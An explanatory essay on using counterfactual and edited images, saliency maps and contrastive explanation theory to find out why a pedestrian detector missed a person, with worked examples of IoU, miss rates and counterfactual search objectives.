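# Using changed images to find out why a classifier missed a pedestrian

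## What counts as a missed pedestrian, and what a changed image can test

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding the people in a camera image and marking where each one is. Automated vehicles rely on it, and current systems mostly use deep neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs and produce no explanation of their output. When a network misses a person who is plainly in the picture, an engineer can look for the reason by changing something in the picture, running the network again, and checking whether it now detects the person. This approach belongs to explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. The results are called counterfactual explanations because they concern what the model would have output for a picture that differs from the real one. The approach requires a clear definition of what the model outputs and what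 counts as a missed pedestrian.

### From a photograph to a list of boxes

Strictly, a classifier gives one label to the whole image it receives, although people often use the word more loosely when they say that "the classifier" missed someone. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, uses a classifier in the strict sense, which takes a street scene and returns either "move forward" or "stop". A classifier can also label a crop, a small rectangle cut from a photograph, as "person" or "no person", but then someone has already decided where to look. A detector takes the whole street scene, with any number of people in it, and returns a list. Each entry has a box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in that class.

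*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes most detectors as pipelines that produce the list in stages. First, a network turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record visual patterns. The detector then proposes candidate regions. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, passes on 1,000 of these, while RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, processes 163,206. One component then adjusts the edges of every candidate, and another gives it a score for each class and for "background", meaning none of the classes. A threshold removes the candidates with low scores. Several of the remaining candidates usually lie on the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) presents a detector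 that does not need this step, but reports that most detectors in the widely used YOLO family still depend on it.

The few boxes on the screen are therefore what remains of a much longer list of candidates. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a vector d = [L, O, P]. L holds the corner coordinates of the box, O is its "objectness" (the probability that it contains an object of any kind), and P lists the probabilities of the classes. Some detectors have no O. Earlier YOLO models multiply the objectness by the class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 for "person".

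### When a box counts as a match

To decide whether a detector found a particular person, evaluators compare its boxes with a box that a human annotator drew. The two never agree to the pixel, so the comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose a real box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detector's box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.60. If the detector's box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would fall to 2,000 ÷ 6,000 = 0.33, although the box would still cover half of the real one.

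The usual overlap threshold is 0.5. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) recaps the protocol of the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, under which a real box without a match above that value is a false negative, or a miss. Each person can have only one match. If several detected boxes qualify, the rules in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) give the match to the box with the highest score and count the rest as false positives. So if the detector puts a single box on two people walking close together, at least one of them is a miss.

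The miss rate is then a simple fraction, with FN for the people missed and TP for the people matched:

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN)

If a test set contains 200 pedestrians and the detector matches 170, the miss rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. The figure means little without the threshold that goes with it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in European cities and repeated the count at four thresholds. Two of the detectors came out like this:

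| Score threshold | Miss rate, ALFNet | Miss rate, Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.17% | 1.20% |
| 0.25 | 34.11% | 5.63% |
| 0.50 | 43.94% | 8.14% |
| 0.75 | 60.62% | 10.80% |

Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer pedestrians but draw more boxes where nobody is standing. Researchers therefore tend to publish a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, chosen so that the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. It is useful for ranking detectors but less useful for judging a particular car, which runs at one threshold.

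The miss rate also depends on which people are counted. The most common test on the CityPersons dataset covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) show a scene in which this rule excludes someone standing directly in front of the vehicle. They trained 44 detectors and looked separately at clearly visible people within about 22 metres, their estimate of the distance an automatic braking system needs at 30 km/h. Even with the threshold at 0.01, seven detectors each missed one of these 348 people, a miss rate of 0.29%. The highest threshold at which a detector still achieved its lowest miss rate on this group varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design, so a score of 0.31 from one detector is hard to compare with a score of 0.31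 from another.

### Three ways to miss

A pedestrian can go missing because no candidate box lies on them well enough to match. There may also be a well-placed box whose score falls below the threshold. Or the box is well placed and confident but carries the wrong class, as when a person pushing a bicycle comes out as a cyclist. (A detector that knows only one class, "pedestrian", cannot fail in this last way.)

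A missing box and a low-scoring box look the same on the screen because neither is displayed. Telling them apart requires reading the candidates that the threshold removed. The table above allows a rough estimate of how many misses are of each kind. ALFNet misses 43.94% of people at a threshold of 0.50 and only 7.17% with no threshold, so about 84% of its misses at 0.50 are people for whom it placed a matching box but scored it too low. For Cascade R-CNN, the share is about 85%. Both shares are probably a little high, since a detector without a threshold outputs many boxes, and some will match a person by chance.

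Miller and colleagues reached a similar result by looking inside the detectors. They ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, at a threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. In 58.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 77.9% of RetinaNet's, the detector had a well-placed candidate box, but none of the box's class scores reached the threshold. The detectors chose the wrong class in 12.2% and 9.5% of misses, respectively, and had no well-placed box in 22.5% and 6.0%. In the remaining misses, about 7% for each detector, a well-placed box had the right class and a sufficient score, but non-maximum suppression deleted it in favour of a worse-placed box that scored higher.

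These shares cover all 80 classes, not just people, and they change with the setting. Wrong classes became the main cause on photographs of household objects held at odd angles in front of a robot. The scores caused most of the cases where a detector's box overlapped the object badly, even though such a box suggests a fault in the component that places boxes.

### The running example

The following case is invented. At dusk, a car's camera photographs a pedestrian from the side. The pedestrian stands with legs together, and a parked car hides both shins. The detector puts a "person" box in the right place, with an IoU above 0.5. This box is the best match for the pedestrian, but it scores 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50. The software therefore discards the box, and the final output contains no pedestrian.

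This is a miss by score. With a threshold of 0.25 there would be nothing to explain, so the question is really why the score stayed at 0.31 when it needed to reach 0.50. Anyone who looks at the photograph can think of reasons:

- There is too little light.
- The clothing is about as dark as whatever is behind it, which leaves a weak outline.
- A person seen from the side is a narrower shape than one seen from the front or back.
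- With the legs together, the open-legged outline of a walker is absent.
- The hidden shins take away part of the body.
- The parked car matters in its own right, say because its edges run into the pedestrian's, and would matter even if it hid nothing.
- Something else nearby interferes, such as a post or a shop window.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found higher miss rates for side views, parallel legs and hidden lower bodies. Those three conditions are therefore plausible causes of this miss, but a pattern across many thousands of people does not show what caused a single case. All seven conditions are present in the photograph, and it may take two or three of them together to keep the score low. Changing the photograph does not show why training left the detector with this weakness.

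### What a saliency map shows

The usual first tool is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the photograph that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, makes one for a detector without any access to its insides:

1. Generate about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible, and the program then enlarges it to the size of the photograph with soft edges.
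2. Lay each mask over the photograph and run the detector on the result.
3. Among all the boxes that come out, take the one most similar to the target box. Similarity is the product of three numbers: the IoU, the agreement between the class probabilities, and the objectness. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.36.
4. Add up all the masks, each weighted by its similarity. Regions that tended to be visible when the similarity was high come out hot.

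The method can be used on missed pedestrians because an analyst can supply the target box when the detector produced none. In one published case, the detector had missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues take such a map as a sign that the model registered the useful features and that the loss happened later in processing. A map with no relevant highlighted region suggests that the model never learned the features.

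There is some disagreement about how much masking helps when the outcome is an absence. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that mask-based explanations of a tumour classifier are less informative when the model found no tumour, because they are meant to locate one, and it uses counterfactual images for those cases. The two positions are compatible, at least for a miss by score. If a box scores 0.31, its score can rise and fall as the masks change, and D-RISE can measure those changes. D-RISE has very little to measure if no box comes near the person under any mask.

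The more serious limit is that a heat map shows where the classifier was sensitive to the image, but not what it was sensitive to there. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a driving model that stops at a traffic light. A map can usefully show that the decision depended on the light, but it leaves out the more important fact that the light was red. Suppose the map of the dusk photograph highlights the pedestrian's lower legs. That would fit five of the suspected causes, namely the closed stance, the hidden shins, dark trousers on a dark road, poor light at ground level and the bumper of the parked car. All five involve the same patch of pixels, and a heat map has only one value per pixel, so it can't separate them.

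Maps that highlight the surroundings have the same problem. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) applied saliency maps to objects that Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, had failed to report, and in one case traced the failure to a corkboard in the scene. The map does not show whether the corkboard's colour, texture or clutter caused the failure. Maps of the same prediction can also differ by method. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) shows two saliency methods producing different maps for one classifier's prediction on a photograph of a goldfinch.

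### Changing what a region contains

To separate suspects that share a region, one has to alter them one at a time. The photograph whose outcome needs explaining is the query image, here the dusk scene. A variant is any altered version of it that goes to the detector: the same street in daylight, say, or the same pedestrian with the parked car gone. What happened, no retained box on the pedestrian, is the fact. The foil is the alternative that one sets against it, here a retained "person" box, and a foil image is an image that shows this alternative. (Theories of contrast have a good deal to say about which foil a "why" question calls for.)

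A counterfactual image is a variant that stays close to the query image and gets the other outcome. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues ask for changes that are minimal and that a person can interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* acknowledges that in principle any image with a different classification would do, but says the quality of the explanation depends on how similar the new image is to the original. A photograph of someone else crossing an empty square at noon might well score 0.95, but it would explain nothing about the dusk scene because everything in it is different.

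A counterfactual image for a classifier needs only a different label, but one for a detector must get the missed pedestrian detected. Let s(x) be the score of the best "person" box that matches this pedestrian in image x. The query image has s(x) = 0.31, and a counterfactual image x′ needs s(x′) ≥ 0.50, with as little difference between x and x′ as possible. The box must match this pedestrian because a variant in which a second person walks into view and gets a box changes the output without correcting the miss. It is also useful to record the score as well as whether the outcome flipped, because a variant that reaches 0.45 is not a counterfactual image but is still evidence about the suspected cause it altered.

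A program that searches pixel by pixel for the smallest change tends to produce an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but gets a different output from the classifier. Such an image meets the formal condition, but an engineer can't interpret the change. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by restricting the search to images that can be produced by a generator, a model that has learned from many photographs to make realistic new ones. A person can see and name the resulting changes, such as a traffic light going from red to green.

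*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) measures how much such images help to explain why an image classifier has low confidence, a question close to that of the dusk pedestrian. It uses six known causes, including brightness, contrast and noise. A language model that can read images named the right cause about a fifth of the time without counterfactual images. With images from the three better methods of the five tested, it was right closer to a third of the time, so most of its explanations were still wrong. Accuracy came near 100% after further training on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations, but nobody has such data for real missed pedestrians.

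## Which contrast the question calls for

Seven conditions could have kept the dusk pedestrian's score at 0.31, but listing all seven would be a poor answer for an engineer who asks why the detector missed this person. A common view in philosophy is that "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", so the cause worth naming depends on Q. Each changed image shows one particular Q, so someone has to choose Q before editing the image.

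### How a foil picks out a cause

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains the fire. This may be because the spark is a change and the oxygen a standing condition. On the contrastive view, it is because the oxygen would have been there even without the fire. Hilton (1991) makes the same point about the decision to drop the atomic bomb. The war between the United States and Japan was necessary for that decision, but it has no explanatory value because it would also have been going on in the imagined case where no bomb fell.

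*Contrastive explanation*, by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2021), brings this literature into AI. (He is not the Miller of *What's in the Black Box?*) His earlier survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science found that people ask contrastive questions even when they leave Q unspoken. They tend to ask when something surprises them, and Q is what they had expected. Miller retells Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked by a journalist why he robbed banks and supposedly replied that the money was there. That answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all.

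In 1990 Lipton turned the idea into a rule, the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must name a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding to it happened in the case of Q. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture "crow". The beak and feathers are reasons for the label, but a magpie has them too, so the answer to "why a crow rather than a magpie?" has to cite a difference between the birds, such as the magpie's white colouring.

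Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about a compound fact, "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the compound question is much harder because it requires full explanations of both P and not-Q, whereas someone can answer the "rather than" question without knowing most of the causes. Lipton's reply applies well to the dusk pedestrian. Nobody knows every cause of the 0.31 score, but an engineer can still find out why it was 0.31 rather than 0.50.

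Hesslow's version, from the 1980s, compares an object with a reference class, meaning the other objects that the questioner has in mind. A cause C explains why object a has property E if it passes two tests:

1. If the other objects in the reference class had also had C, they would have had E.
2. If a had lacked C, it would have lacked E.

Suppose a barn burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette passes both tests, since it would have set other barns alight and this barn would have survived without it. Oxygen fails the first test because other barns are full of it and do not burn. This result depends heavily on the reference class. If the other barns were on a planet without oxygen, the oxygen in this one would be the interesting part of the explanation.

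### Three contrasts for the dusk pedestrian

Khalifa, who defends the contrastive view, points out that asking why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from asking why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Van Bouwel and Weber classified such questions in 2002, and Miller adopts their scheme. It includes the plain question "why does object a have property P?" and three contrastive ones: the P-contrast (why does a have P rather than Q?), the O-contrast (why does a have P while object b has Q?) and the T-contrast (why does a have P now, but Q at another time?).

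All three fit the dusk scene if we invent a few more details. A second pedestrian waits next to the first, also side-on, with legs together and shins hidden behind the same parked car, but wearing a pale coat. The detector gives the second pedestrian a score of 0.71. One second later, the first pedestrian has stepped clear of the car, with legs apart and shins visible, and the first pedestrian's score rises to 0.64. The table compares the missed pedestrian with each of these detections.

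| Suspected cause of the miss | Neighbour in the same photograph | Same pedestrian a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Too little light | Same | Same |
| Dark clothing on a dark background | **Differs** | Same |
| Side view | Same | Same |
| Legs together | Same | **Differs** |
| Hidden shins | Same | **Differs** |
| Edges of the parked car | Same | **Differs** |
| Post or shop window nearby | May differ | May differ |

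The possible explanations depend on the comparison. If the question is why the detector missed this pedestrian but found the neighbour, clothing is the obvious candidate, and light is ruled out because both people stood in the same light. If the question is why it missed the pedestrian in this frame but found them a second later, clothing is ruled out because it didn't change, and the stance, the shins and the car remain as candidates. These three changed together, so the two frames alone can't separate their effects. An edited image can separate them by parting the legs while leaving the car where it was.

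The P-contrast is the question of why the detector missed this pedestrian at this moment rather than detecting them. There is no second case to look at, so comparison can't rule out any of the seven suspects. The answer depends on which imagined scene we use as the case where the detector succeeds. If it finds the pedestrian on the same street by day, with nothing else changed, the light explains the miss. If it finds them when the parked car is removed instead, the explanation is the car or the shins.

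A condition shared by both cases in a comparison may still be a cause. The missed pedestrian and the neighbour both appear at dusk, but dark clothing may only be a problem at dusk. If so, "because of the dark clothes" correctly answers the question about the neighbour but would mislead someone predicting what would happen at noon.

Hesslow's first test means putting a dark coat on the neighbour, and the second means putting a pale coat on the missed pedestrian. Both edits are worth making. Suppose the neighbour still scores 0.66 in a dark coat, but the pale coat lifts the missed pedestrian's score to 0.58. The clothing then fails the first test and passes the second, so something else must also separate the two people, perhaps the wall behind them. Most counterfactual methods edit only the missed case.

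### An imagined foil or a second real case

Miller draws a firm line between a foil that never happened and a comparison case that did. He calls "why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question, and "why P here but Q there?" a bi-factual one. The P-contrast belongs to the counterfactual questions, the O-contrast and T-contrast to the bi-factual ones. To define what counts as an answer, he uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with functions that fix the value of each from the values of others. In this framework, which he takes from Halpern and Pearl, some set of values is an actual cause of an event if three things hold:

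1. The values and the event are both real.
2. With other values in their place, and some of the remaining variables held where they were, the event would not have happened.
3. No smaller set would do.

Miller's example is a toy program that identifies arthropods from five features. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings, and each of these is an actual cause of the output "bee". A fly also has six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so the answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" contains only two pairs of values, a stinger versus none and four wings versus two. Miller insists on pairs because an explanation of a contrast should state both what was there and what the foil needed.

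A question about an imagined foil takes more work to answer than one about two real pictures, because someone must first find a situation in which the program would have answered "fly", and the model must allow that situation. With two real pictures, the second situation is already given. Miller knew of no explainable-AI work on bi-factual questions in 2021, although clinicians in one study of an intensive-care system had asked to see past patients who resembled the current one but did not necessarily have the same diagnosis. His definition also covers two versions of a model. If last month's detector found the dusk pedestrian and this month's does not, the photograph is the same, so the difference must lie in the network.

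A street photograph is harder to analyse than the toy program because the detector receives pixels, with no separate input for coat colour. To say that the coat caused the miss, we need an edit that changes only the coat, and people can disagree about whether a given edit does that.

Wang, Wang and colleagues apply both kinds of question to whole-image classifiers in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. To explain why a picture was classified as a hummingbird rather than a nightingale, their program changes the pixels to lower the hummingbird score and raise the nightingale score while holding all other class scores steady. It then compares the network's internal features before and after the change, and draws a heat map for each of the two classes. For two real images, *a* and *b*, they split "why is *a* P while *b* is Q?" into "why is *a* P rather than Q?" and "why is *b* Q rather than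 P?". This is workable, but it replaces one real comparison with two imagined ones, which loses the main convenience of having a second real image.

### The smallest change that works

The most influential recipe for an imagined foil comes from a paper about people whom a computer has turned down. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, want a bank to be able to say: your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan. Such a statement doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model. To find it, a program searches for an altered input x′ that solves

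min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output, and d is a measure of distance. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, and d penalizes changes to the original input. In practice, the program starts with a small weight λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

For the dusk pedestrian, f is the score s and y′ is 0.50. Let d be the average change in a pixel's brightness, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The following invented figures show where the search ends up:

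1. If the program leaves the photograph alone, d is 0 and the squared term is (0.31 − 0.50)² = 0.0361. The cost is 0.0361λ, which is 0.36 when λ is 10 and 3.61 when λ is 100. As λ grows, doing nothing becomes expensive.
2. Suppose that turning dusk into day changes the average pixel by 40 levels and brings the score to 0.50. The squared term vanishes, and the cost is 40 whatever λ is.
3. The program can also calculate, for every pixel, whether a little more or a little less brightness would raise the score. It moves each pixel one level in the helpful direction. A photograph of 640 by 480 has 307,200 pixels, so if their effects simply add up, each has to contribute only about 0.0000006 to close the gap of 0.19.
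4. If this faint pattern also brings the score to 0.50, its cost is 1. It beats the untouched photograph as soon as λ passes 28, and it beats daylight at every λ.

The search returns an adversarial example. This image fully satisfies the objective because it has the target score and lies very close to the query image, but an engineer who looks at it sees the same dusk street as before. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues openly call this a counterfactual "by a different name".

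The difference condition suggests why the result is so unsatisfying. Image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to such patterns, and a similar one could probably make the detector lose the neighbour in the pale coat. If both people's scores are this fragile, the fragility is a background condition they share, and it cannot explain why the detector missed one and found the other. It is still important for security.

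Wachter and colleagues show how much the proposed changes depend on the distance d. Their example is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, which the data records as 0 or 1. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the program proposed races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students who really had 2.7 and 3.7. Dividing each change by the usual spread of that variable brought the grades back into a sensible range.

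For general use, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" recommends adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median). This favours answers that change only a few variables, which people find easier to follow. On a photograph, it would favour altering a few pixels sharply, but a scatter of odd pixels is no easier to read than a faint pattern. The paper's other fixes don't work on photographs either. A race of 0.3 is easy to recognise as impossible when race is coded as 0 or 1, but every pixel of the adversarial photograph already has a permitted value. The problem is the combination of values, and nobody has a list of the combinations that a camera can produce.

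Wachter and colleagues suspect that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. In 2017 they thought that counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain images, because there was no good description of the space of real images.

### Closeness against plausibility

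The objective therefore needs a further condition, plausibility, which is how likely a camera on a real road would be to record the variant. Plausibility often conflicts with closeness. If an engineer brightens only the pedestrian in a street scene at dusk, few pixels change, but the pedestrian looks like a cut-out from another photograph. To make the light believable, the engineer also has to change the sky, the road, the shop windows and the shadows, which moves the variant far from the query image.

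Staying close to the original image makes it easier to tell why the detector's result changed, because every change made for realism adds another possible cause. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the brightened cut-out, the cause must be the pedestrian's brightness or a flaw in the edit. In the relit street, it could be the pedestrian, the paler road behind the legs, or the missing reflection in the window.

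The argument for using plausible images is that the detector learned from real photographs, so its behaviour on impossible ones may have little to do with why it fails on the road. The cut-out has a hard bright edge that no pedestrian has, and the detector may respond to that. A plausible variant also shows a scene that engineers can photograph or add to the training data. In the loan example, Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest varying income together with career so that the imagined applicant is realistic.

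In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a small distance from a real photograph does little to guarantee that an altered image is plausible. Wang and colleagues rely on closeness when they cap the pixel distance between the original and the altered image, and say that the cap keeps the altered image near the data. The faint pattern is a strong objection. It is well within any reasonable cap, yet on Wachter and colleagues' account the altered image is outside the space of real images.

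Researchers often measure a changed image's plausibility by its resemblance to the training data, but a detector is likely to do badly on scenes that are rare in that data. A wheelchair user crossing in sleet is possible, yet such a measure might give the scene a low score and steer the search towards a person walking in sunshine. It is probably best to set a minimum level of plausibility and then choose the variant closest to the original image among those that meet it. An implausible variant may still be useful as a first hint, provided that a realistic one confirms it.

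### What one successful variant establishes

Suppose the search succeeds, and the pedestrian gets a box in a plausible variant with an overcast midday sky. How far does the result reach? Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that the word "counterfactual" covers five different claims, and they prove which virtues a method can combine. They work with inputs that have a finite number of features, each with a finite number of values. Here is an invented detector that depends only on the light and the pedestrian's clothing:

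| Light | Black clothing | Grey clothing | Yellow clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | Missed (the query) | Missed | Detected |
| Overcast | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Noon | Detected | Detected | Detected |

(Grey clothes vanish against a grey street under a grey sky.) For the pedestrian in black at dusk, the five types give these answers, leaving out longer combinations that contain a shorter answer:

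| Type | What it names | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every missed scene shares | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | A part of this scene that ends the miss whatever replaces it, with the rest unchanged | Dusk |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that guarantee detection in every scene that has them | Noon; yellow; overcast with black |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same guarantee, but only from values that are new to this scene | Noon; yellow |
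| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that end the miss in this scene | Noon; yellow; overcast |

"Overcast" appears on its own only in the last row. The detector finds this pedestrian under an overcast sky, but it would still miss someone in grey under the same sky. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that looks for the nearest input with a different outcome produces credulous sufficient reasons, and they include Wachter and colleagues' method. So a successful variant supports a claim about one scene, and the broader claim that "this detector copes with overcast light" requires evidence from other scenes.

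Their framework has nine axioms, or properties one might want from an explanation method, and they identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy. One that bears directly on missed pedestrians combines Success (there is always an answer), Novelty (the answer contains only values absent from the query) and Strong Validity (every input with those values gets a different outcome). For example, a detector might miss dark clothes on a dark road and pale clothes on snow, but find people in the other two cases. For the person in dark clothes on the dark road, "pale clothes" does not guarantee detection, because the detector misses pale clothes on snow. "Snow" fails for the same reason, and so do the two together. No set of new values guarantees detection, even though the detector would have found this person if either the clothes or the background alone had changed.

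No method can satisfy Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together. Nearest-input methods keep Success and Novelty but satisfy only Weak Validity, which requires only that the new values change the outcome of this particular input. A method can keep Success and Strong Validity by giving up Novelty, but then the complete description of any detected scene qualifies as an answer, even a scene of a stranger in an empty square at noon. Necessary reasons are attractive because they are short. "It was the dusk" covers every other kind of light at once, and Amgoud and Cooper argue, from cognitive science and not from a test on users, that such reasons suit people's preference for brief explanations. But necessary reasons may not exist, and they are laborious to confirm in a scene with many features. One run of the detector is enough to check a credulous reason, whereas a sceptical one requires trying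 every alternative.

Amgoud and Cooper treat plausibility, along with minimal size and similarity, as a way to choose among candidates a method has already found, not as one of the nine axioms. They warn that requiring changes the user can make may leave no candidates, and strictly requiring plausibility could presumably do the same.

The theorems formally apply to digital photographs, which have finitely many pixels with finitely many values, but a reason given as a list of pixel values isn't useful. Reasons given as named conditions, such as "dusk" and "black", are readable, but these conditions don't fully determine a real detector's output. It may find one person in black at dusk and miss the next.

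### When a program chooses the foil

People often don't state their foil, but software can choose one for them. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that uses the class the model rated second most likely. The program gathers data points around the query, labels them with the model's own outputs, and trains a small decision tree to separate the foil class from everything else, giving nearby points more weight. It then finds the foil leaf that is the fewest decisions away from the query's leaf. The explanation consists of the rules that lead to that foil leaf but not to the query's leaf.

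Van der Waa and colleagues tried the method on three small datasets, about iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease, with four kinds of model for each. The explanations averaged 1.33 rules, and the trees agreed well with the models they imitated (a mean F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers acknowledge that the second most likely class may not be the contrast the user has in mind, and they suggest asking the user or learning from feedback. The nearest leaf may also cover only a few data points or classify them badly, so they propose a search that accepts a longer path to reach a more accurate leaf. This is the same trade-off between closeness and plausibility, applied within a decision tree.

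Whether the second-place rule picks the right foil for the dusk pedestrian depends on how the detector keeps its scores. If "background" is one of the classes, the candidate box might have 0.62 for background, 0.31 for person and 0.05 for cyclist, and the rule would correctly pick person as the foil. Many detectors have no background class and discard low scores. The same box might then have 0.31 for person and 0.08 for bicycle. The rule would pick bicycle, and the explanation would cover why the box scored higher for person than for bicycle instead of why the detector missed the pedestrian. If no candidate box lies on the pedestrian, there are no scores to rank.

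Many different events would have led the classifier to detect the pedestrian, so the obvious foil, "detected", is too broad. Lipton made this point about the barn. To explain why it burned down rather than not burning down, one would need the complete causes of the fire, including oxygen. Similarly, to explain why the classifier missed the pedestrian rather than not missing them, one would need to consider all seven suspected causes again.

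A usable foil must specify the kind of detection that failed to happen. For the dusk pedestrian, it is a "person" box in the same place with a score of at least 0.50. If the detector had reported a cyclist, the foil would be the same box with the right class, and a variant that only raised the score would make the error worse. If there had been no candidate box, the foil would be any box that matches the pedestrian, even one with a score of 0.10. The engineer can tell which case applies by looking at the discarded candidates.

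That settles the output side of the foil. On the scene side, the miss could be compared with the neighbour in the pale coat, the same pedestrian a second later or the same street by day. Which comparison to use depends on what the engineer expected and could change, and the detector's records contain nothing about that choice. Someone choosing where to put street lamps has reason to ask about daylight, while someone collecting training photographs may learn more from the neighbour's coat.

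## Tests that remove or replace parts of the photograph

After choosing a foil, an engineer has to make a picture that shows it. The methods that take the least work keep the photograph and change one region, by covering it, painting something else there or copying in part of another picture. Researchers developed most of these methods on classifiers that give one label to a whole image, usually with images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They used pictures of birds, dogs and digits, as well as medical scans, so any conclusion about the dusk pedestrian is an inference.

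### Grey, blur and noise

If the shop window near the pedestrian at dusk caused the miss, painting it grey should raise the pedestrian score. Early methods filled a region with the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the photograph or random noise. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) object that such fillings ignore the surrounding pixels and produce pictures unlike any in the training data.

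Researchers tested a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They removed pixels at random from 1,000 photographs, which should leave enough of each object to recognise, and filled the gaps in several ways. The classifier's confidence in the right label was much lower when the gaps were filled with grey, blur or noise than with content from an image generator. So when a grey patch lowers the classifier's confidence, part of the drop may come from the patch itself.

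Painting the parked car grey or blurring it still leaves the pedestrian's shins hidden behind a grey patch or a smear. Removing the car requires filling in what was behind it, including the shins.

### Painting in something likely

Chang and colleagues let a generator fill the gap, and they also let a program search for the region to replace. Let x be the photograph and z a mask with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to replace. The generator looks at the kept pixels and proposes content x̂ for the rest:

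variant = z · x + (1 − z) · x̂

The classifier's confidence p in the label enters as log-odds, s = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale the dusk pedestrian's 0.31 would be −0.80, and the threshold of 0.50 would be 0. There are two versions of the search, each with a weight λ that sets how much the size of the region counts:

- **Deletion:** minimise s(variant) + λ × (number of pixels replaced). This finds the smallest region whose replacement destroys the label.
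- **Preservation:** minimise −s(variant) + λ × (number of pixels kept). This finds the smallest region that keeps the label when the generator repaints everything else.

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the program gives each pixel its own probability of being replaced, starting at one half. It draws a batch of masks using these probabilities, fills in the masked pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. After 300 batches, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities form a heat map.

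Deletion is the more obvious way to find which region matters, but its maps had more stray marks away from the object than preservation maps did. Chang and colleagues suspect the deletion task is too easy, because the classifier can switch from the right label to any of 999 others. Adversarial examples rely on the same freedom. They used preservation for their remaining experiments.

The generator helped on one measure, which gives a lower, better score when the classifier stays confident on a small crop. The search scored −0.02 with the strongest generator and between 0.73 and 0.84 with grey, blur or noise. In another test, on 1,533 correctly labelled photographs, the researchers replaced pixels in order of importance until the classifier's score fell. Maps made with the strongest generator needed the fewest replacements. The same generator painted the replacements, which may have favoured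 those maps, but maps from two other context-based fillings also needed fewer replacements than the older ones.

The maps were poor at locating objects. A box drawn around the highlighted pixels failed to match the labelled object in 57.0% of photographs, whereas a box placed in the middle of every photograph failed in only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a serious fault, because a classifier may use an object's surroundings. Their map for one photograph of a fish highlights the net around the fish.

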